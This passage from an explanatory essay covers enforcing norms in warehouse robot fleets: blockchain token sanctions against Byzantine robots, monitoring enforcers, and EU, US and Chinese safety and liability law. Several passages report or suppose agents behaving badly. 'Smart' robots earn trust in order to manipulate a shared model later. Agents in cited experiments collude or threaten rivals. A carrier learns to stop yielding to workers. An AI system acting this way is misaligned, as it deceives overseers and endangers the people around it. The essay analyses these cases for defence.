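Discarding extreme reports is also the wrong rule for warnings. If only one carrier can see a worker behind a rack, its report is the extreme one, and the others would discard it. Nearby robots should instead slow down when even one robot reports a person. A faulty carrier could then delay the whole fleet with false warnings, but delay is much less harmful than hitting a worker.

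### Tokens and a shared ledger

Discarding a bad report doesn't stop its sender from sending another. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) proposes that robots build a shared blocklist from their accusations of one another. Other researchers charge robots for taking part and keep the accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that the robots copy among themselves so that no single robot can rewrite it.

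Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, used programs on a blockchain to identify and exclude Byzantine members of a swarm. A swarm containing Byzantine robots made better collective decisions this way than with an existing method. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, added tokens and ran experiments in which real and simulated swarms estimated what fraction of the floor tiles were white. A robot needs tokens to submit an estimate, and a program on the blockchain distributes them according to what each robot contributes. Robots that keep sending bad estimates run out of tokens and lose their influence.

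This sanction also removes the means to offend again. It makes fake identities less useful too, because an identity without tokens can't take part. But a robot can behave well until it has enough tokens to misbehave. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested this in a swarm whose members train a shared model. "Smart" Byzantine robots first submitted good work to earn tokens, which they could later spend on manipulating the model. When there were three or more of them, they consistently earned more than the honest robots, which began to lose tokens and drop out.

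The reputation formula with escalating penalties has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent with 100 upheld reports can file five false ones and still have a reputation of 102/148, or 0.69, which is above a newcomer's. A checker that examines each report limits the damage, but the agent has still caused five needless investigations of its rivals. Counting only recent conduct would help, since older upheld reports would no longer offset new false ones.

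*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) goes further and lets a swarm control its own membership. New robots can join, and the members have to remove Byzantine robots before they take over. The experiments with real robots started with eight in a one-square-metre arena and allowed up to 24 to be active at once. To save time, the robots checked for Byzantine behaviour every two and a half minutes, and the researchers waited two minutes after a removal before adding replacements.

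At that pace, a swarm can protect an estimate that it builds up slowly, but a carrier moving at 1 metre per second travels 150 metres between two such checks, so no system of this kind could stop it from hitting someone. A single warehouse also has less need for a blockchain than an open swarm. If everyone trusts the site's operator, an ordinary database can hold the accounts. A shared ledger makes more sense where rival suppliers would suspect each other of altering the records.

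### Faults, false accusations and collusion

The immediate defence against a Byzantine robot is the same whether it is broken or hostile, but the next step depends on which it is. If the visiting carrier enters the gap because dust covers its camera, the lens needs cleaning. Moving the carrier down the queue won't help, and escalating penalties would eventually expel it for an easily fixed fault.

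Logs from outside the planner can help identify the cause. If the planner ordered a stop and the wheels kept turning, the brakes or the motor controller are probably at fault. If the planner ordered the carrier into the gap while its own data showed a handover, the software failed to apply the norm. If its data showed no handover, the sensors or the recognition software missed it. Nobody has to decide whether the machine "meant" to disobey. The warehouse should take the carrier out of the aisle in all three cases, but only the second gives it grounds to charge the supplier for breaking a rule.

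Sometimes no single robot is at fault. Two carriers and the humanoid may each stop in a permitted place but together block the way to the fire exit. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible autonomy and context in human-agent collectives*, assigns norms to whole teams of people and software agents, then splits each norm into obligations for individual members. If "keep the exit route clear" were split this way, one carrier would have the duty to move, and a sanction could apply to that carrier alone.

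An accused robot also needs protection against a majority. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, some bad agents tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their competitors, although this was rare. Carriers running the same software could all decide to report a rival's machine without exchanging messages. A warehouse could require evidence from another supplier's robot or a fixed camera before it excludes a robot for long. A short suspension on weaker evidence is reasonable when a person may be in danger, because losing a few minutes of a carrier's work is much less serious than an injury that could take a worker's hand.

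### Who sanctions the enforcer?

An enforcer can fail to act, act wrongly or use its power for its own benefit. Yan and colleagues deal with the first problem by writing sanctions into the program as separate elements, each with its own conditions. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and isn't in an emergency, the program issues a fine. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply it. If he doesn't, the program issues another sanction, which removes Bob from the system.

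In the aisle, Alice could be a carrier that has to leave the gap unless it is braking for a person. Bob could be the traffic manager, which has to lower the carrier's priority if the carrier breaks that rule. The program only records that a sanction is due, so something else has to carry it out. Another program could watch whatever removes Bob, but that program would need watching too. The chain has to end with someone outside it, such as a shift supervisor who can switch the traffic manager off.

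The berry game discourages wrongful punishment by penalizing an agent for hitting anyone its classifier labels as approved. When Vinitsky and colleagues tried a lower penalty in the pollution game, it was smaller than the reward for an apple, so an agent could gain by hitting an innocent rival and taking the fruit. The group's reward fell slightly. A supplier whose robots report competitors should likewise lose more from a false report than it gains from a rival's absence.

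The monitor itself can crash. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions if the checking layer stops responding, though they admit that halting can itself cause failures when time is short. A carrier can brake, but the humanoid's balancing software must keep running even when the monitor stops. Qin and colleagues suggest backup monitors, mathematical checks that the rules are consistent, and a separate watchdog program that detects when the monitor has failed. A warehouse can test the system by staging violations at random times with nobody in the aisle and counting how many the monitor detects. Sending compliant carriers through as well would also let it measure f, so it could set penalties from measured rates instead of guesses.

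## Who answers when a robot causes harm?

If a carrier robot breaks a worker's foot, enforcement passes from the shift supervisor to people outside the warehouse, such as a safety inspector, an insurer and perhaps a judge. None of them can usefully punish the robot, so they look for a company that failed in a duty or sold an unsafe product.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are not legally binding in themselves, but Autonomy Global (2026), in an article on the legal risks of robotics, explains that regulators, courts, insurers and business partners often use standards as benchmarks even where the law doesn't require them. A warehouse can write a standard into its purchase contract, so that a supplier whose carrier doesn't meet it is in breach. An insurer can raise the premium if the warehouse ignores the standard. After an accident, a court can treat the standard as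 evidence of what a careful company would have done. Once a published standard describes a hazard, a company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

A harmonised European standard has more force. The European Commission requests it to support a particular law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Here that law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. According to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation sets broad safety requirements, and harmonised standards provide most of the technical detail. If a carrier meets such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker can use another method but must then show that it works.

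The maker of a device that detects people may also assess it in-house if the device follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, the maker must involve an independent body. Even if a machine meets every requirement, a national authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it if it proves dangerous.

Makers of walking humanoids can't yet use this route. According to *Robotics*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, European work on the standard for self-balancing industrial robots began on 9 January 2026. The international text is not due until about May 2028, so makers will have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation for at least 16 months without a standard written for their machines.

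### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Several requirements apply directly to the robots in the aisle:

- An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. Some machines will need both.
- Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run while this function is off.
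- A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do.
- Designers must address the psychological stress of working near a machine as well as the risk of contact.

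The last two requirements make some etiquette legally binding. A humanoid could fail to comply, as well as annoy its coworkers, if they can't tell which box it is reaching for. But the wording is too broad to settle how clear the reach must be, so that will depend largely on future standards.

A walking humanoid has trouble meeting two older requirements, that a power failure must not create a hazardous situation and that a machine must be stable enough not to fall over. If the state of the art can't meet a requirement, the regulation requires the designer only to come as close as possible. The maker of a two-legged robot could rely on this, but an inspector might reply that humanoids on wheeled bases already do the same job without falling.

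Most makers can assess their own machines, but safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an independent assessment. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase. The requirement clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning on site, but a maker could argue that it doesn't cover one that stops learning before it is sold, even though that detector can miss a worker just as easily.

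### The AI Act after its 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. These duties were going to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machines. Since the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity.

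Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* reports that machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the AI Act's framework. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the move as part of a rollback of safeguards. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, is more neutral. It describes the aim as reorganising the duties and warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The move causes no extra delay, because the European Union also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028.

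Only some of a robot's AI counts as a safety component. A vision system that detects people counts because its purpose is to prevent injury, but a program that only shortens routes counts only if its failure would endanger someone. The provider states the intended purpose, so it has some room to describe a traffic-management program as an efficiency tool.

Other parts of the AI Act still matter for robots at work. Software that evaluates workers' performance is high-risk in its own right, and the duties for it apply from 2 December 2027. The Act also generally bans emotion recognition at work, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. A humanoid that learned local norms by inferring annoyance from workers' faces could break that ban, although there is an exception for medical and safety uses. Giving workers a button to register objections would be safer.

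### Proving that a robot was defective

The rules above mostly apply before an accident. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), partly governs compensation afterwards. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

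Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or as a cloud service. A court deciding whether a robot was defective must also consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. If a carrier robot could foreseeably work in a mixed fleet, its maker can't defend it solely by showing how it behaves on its own.

A company is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the sale. Makers lose this defence if the cause was software within their control, including a missing safety update, and a maker that can still send updates retains control. Suppose a carrier robot learns on site that stopping for people holds up the queue, and so no longer stops for them. Its maker can't escape liability simply because the robot stopped for people when it was delivered.

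Defects in such software are hard for an outsider to prove, so the directive helps the claimant. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A carrier driving into a stationary worker in a well-lit aisle would probably count as an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

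The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not stress that falls short of a recognised condition. It also excludes damage to property used only for work. If the two carriers wreck each other and nobody is hurt, the warehouse has to rely on its contracts and insurance.

Protection will be uneven for years. In October 2026, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced in writing the directive into national law and Spain as at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so both directives will apply for about ten years. If an old carrier and a new one together injure someone,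 that person may have the new presumptions only against the new one's maker.

Claims based on carelessness, such as one against a company that used a robot badly, still depend on national law. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. Italy has acted on its own, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by AI systems there have had access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. In Britain, treating software as a product is still only a proposal, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*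 (2026) explains, and the Law Commission's consultation is open until 14 January 2027.

### The United States and China

In the United States, workplace safety enforcement focuses on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots, so its inspectors apply general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. Where no specific rule fits, they can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

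To uphold a citation under that clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard such as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American standard for industrial robots, can help prove that the hazard was recognised and could feasibly be reduced. It helps less with a walking humanoid, because no published standard yet properly addresses the risk of it falling.

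In 2016, Regina Elsea and her colleagues entered a robot's enclosure at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama, to clear a fault. Nobody had locked off the power, and the robot started and fatally crushed her. The company later pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the rule on locking off machines. The court fined it $500,000 and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution. Ordinary penalties are much smaller, with 2025 maximums of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

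Workers' compensation usually prevents an injured American employee from suing her employer, but she can sue the robot's maker under state product liability law. In Europe, a maker uses the CE marking to declare before sale that a machine meets the law, and the United States has no close federal equivalent for industrial robots. The American system therefore relies more on penalties and lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

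China has moved faster on standards specifically for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework that includes a branch on safety and ethics. The framework mainly organises standards that experts still have to write or revise. Any issued as national standards will be mandatory if prefixed GB and recommended if prefixed GB/T. In 2024, industry groups in Shanghai issued non-binding guidelines asking makers to protect human safety and dignity. General law already applies to humanoids. Under the Civil Code, a producer is liable if a defect in its product harms someone, and employers have separate duties under work-safety law.

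### Two makers, one traffic manager

Suppose the two carriers in the aisle come from different makers, a third firm supplies the traffic software, and the warehouse has connected them all. The software reserves the aisle for the first carrier and orders the second to wait. The second drives in anyway, so the first brakes hard, and its crate slides off and breaks the worker's foot. Under the EU rules, each company could bear some responsibility.

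| Company | Possible failure | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the first carrier | The crate slid off during a foreseeable emergency stop | Braking data, load tests, instructions for securing crates |
| Maker of the second carrier | It ignored the order, or drove on after losing contact | Message log, sensor data, software version |
| Traffic software firm | It sent the order late, or to the wrong carrier | Server log, confirmation of receipt, update history |
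| Warehouse | It combined the machines without checking how they interact, or changed their settings | Risk assessment, record of changes, wireless coverage tests |

The second maker can't simply blame a lost message. Under the Machinery Regulation, a failed wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation, and an autonomous machine must perform its safety functions itself, whatever a remote supervisor orders. The second maker's carrier should have stopped when it lost contact, or at least when it detected the worker.

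A warehouse that buys carriers from two suppliers and links them through a traffic manager could unexpectedly take on the manufacturer's duties for the whole team. Under the regulation, machines that work towards the same end under common control count as one machine, and the manufacturer of that combined machine must assess the risks of their interactions. A company that assembles a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The warehouse could avoid these duties by paying an integrator to deliver the complete system under the integrator's name.

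If the carriers share a floor but not a common control system, they may not count as one machine. In that case, no manufacturer has to assess the two fleets together. Each fleet might be safe on its own, but one might keep left while the other keeps right. The duty to notice this conflict would fall mainly on the warehouse, since EU law requires employers to protect their workers in every aspect of their work. The warehouse is also the only company that can easily see both fleets in operation.

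If the worker's damages come to €60,000 and two companies are liable for defective products, she can claim the full amount from either without working out each company's share. The one that pays can then pursue the other. The warehouse's carelessness doesn't reduce what the makers owe her, though her own might. If an insurer has already compensated her and taken over her rights, it can bring the claim in her place.

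Which company is responsible may depend on fractions of a second. Suppose that, at 2.0 seconds past ten o'clock, the traffic server recorded sending the order to wait, and at 2.3 seconds the second carrier recorded entering the aisle. The carrier appears to have entered after the order was sent. But if its clock was half a second fast, it actually entered at 1.8 seconds, before the order was sent. The warehouse should therefore require all its suppliers to synchronise their clocks, and test whether they do.

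### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a more systematic remedy in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argue that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store the robot's sensor readings and relevant data on its internal state. Investigators could then reconstruct what the robot detected, which action it selected and what it did. The box is called ethical because its purpose is to make the people responsible for a robot accountable; it makes no ethical decisions itself.

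A useful record would include the carrier's position, speed, detected people, chosen action, active rules, messages and software version. At 200 bytes per entry and 20 entries a second, an eight-hour shift would take about 115 megabytes, and a year of 250 shifts about 29 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Video takes far more space, so the recorder could keep it only for the minutes around a hard stop or a collision.

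The Machinery Regulation more narrowly requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and that the data be kept for a year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. But these records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. Courts will have to decide how that restriction fits with an injured worker's right to evidence under the Product Liability Directive.

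That right also covers only evidence the company has, so a maker that records everything is more likely to have to hand over proof of its own mistake than one that records little. The worker might still benefit from the rule on excessive difficulty, but she would have to show that a defect was likely. Making recorders compulsory would remove the advantage of keeping poor records.

A recorder may show that a neural network failed to detect the worker, but not why. It also records where workers go and how fast they work, which a manager could misuse. The warehouse could encrypt the data and open it only after an incident, with a workers' representative present. An independent investigator should then compare the data with footage from fixed cameras and witness accounts, because a faulty sensor would make the recording wrong.

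### The Ocado fire

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where wheeled robots drive across a large grid to collect crates. Ocado said three robots had collided. Around 100 firefighters attended, hundreds of staff left the building, and the company had to cancel customers' orders. Neither Ocado nor the fire brigade reported any injuries.

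The company had no obvious reason to invent a collision between its own machines, so its claim that they collided is credible. But it didn't explain why they collided. A software error, a lost message, a broken wheel or debris on the track could each have caused the collision, and each would be a different kind of failure. The company also didn't establish how the collision started a fire, or whether any robot broke a traffic rule. The earlier fire that destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019 doesn't help answer these questions, because the company traced it to an electrical fault in a charging unit.

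The case also provides little evidence about mixed fleets, since Ocado develops both its robots and the software that directs them. Even the new EU directive would exclude damage to the robots and the building from product liability, because the company used them only for business. Recorders on the three robots might have established the cause of the collision if the data had survived. A memory card in a burning robot lacks the fire protection of an aircraft's recorder, so each robot would need to send a copy of its data to a server outside the building.
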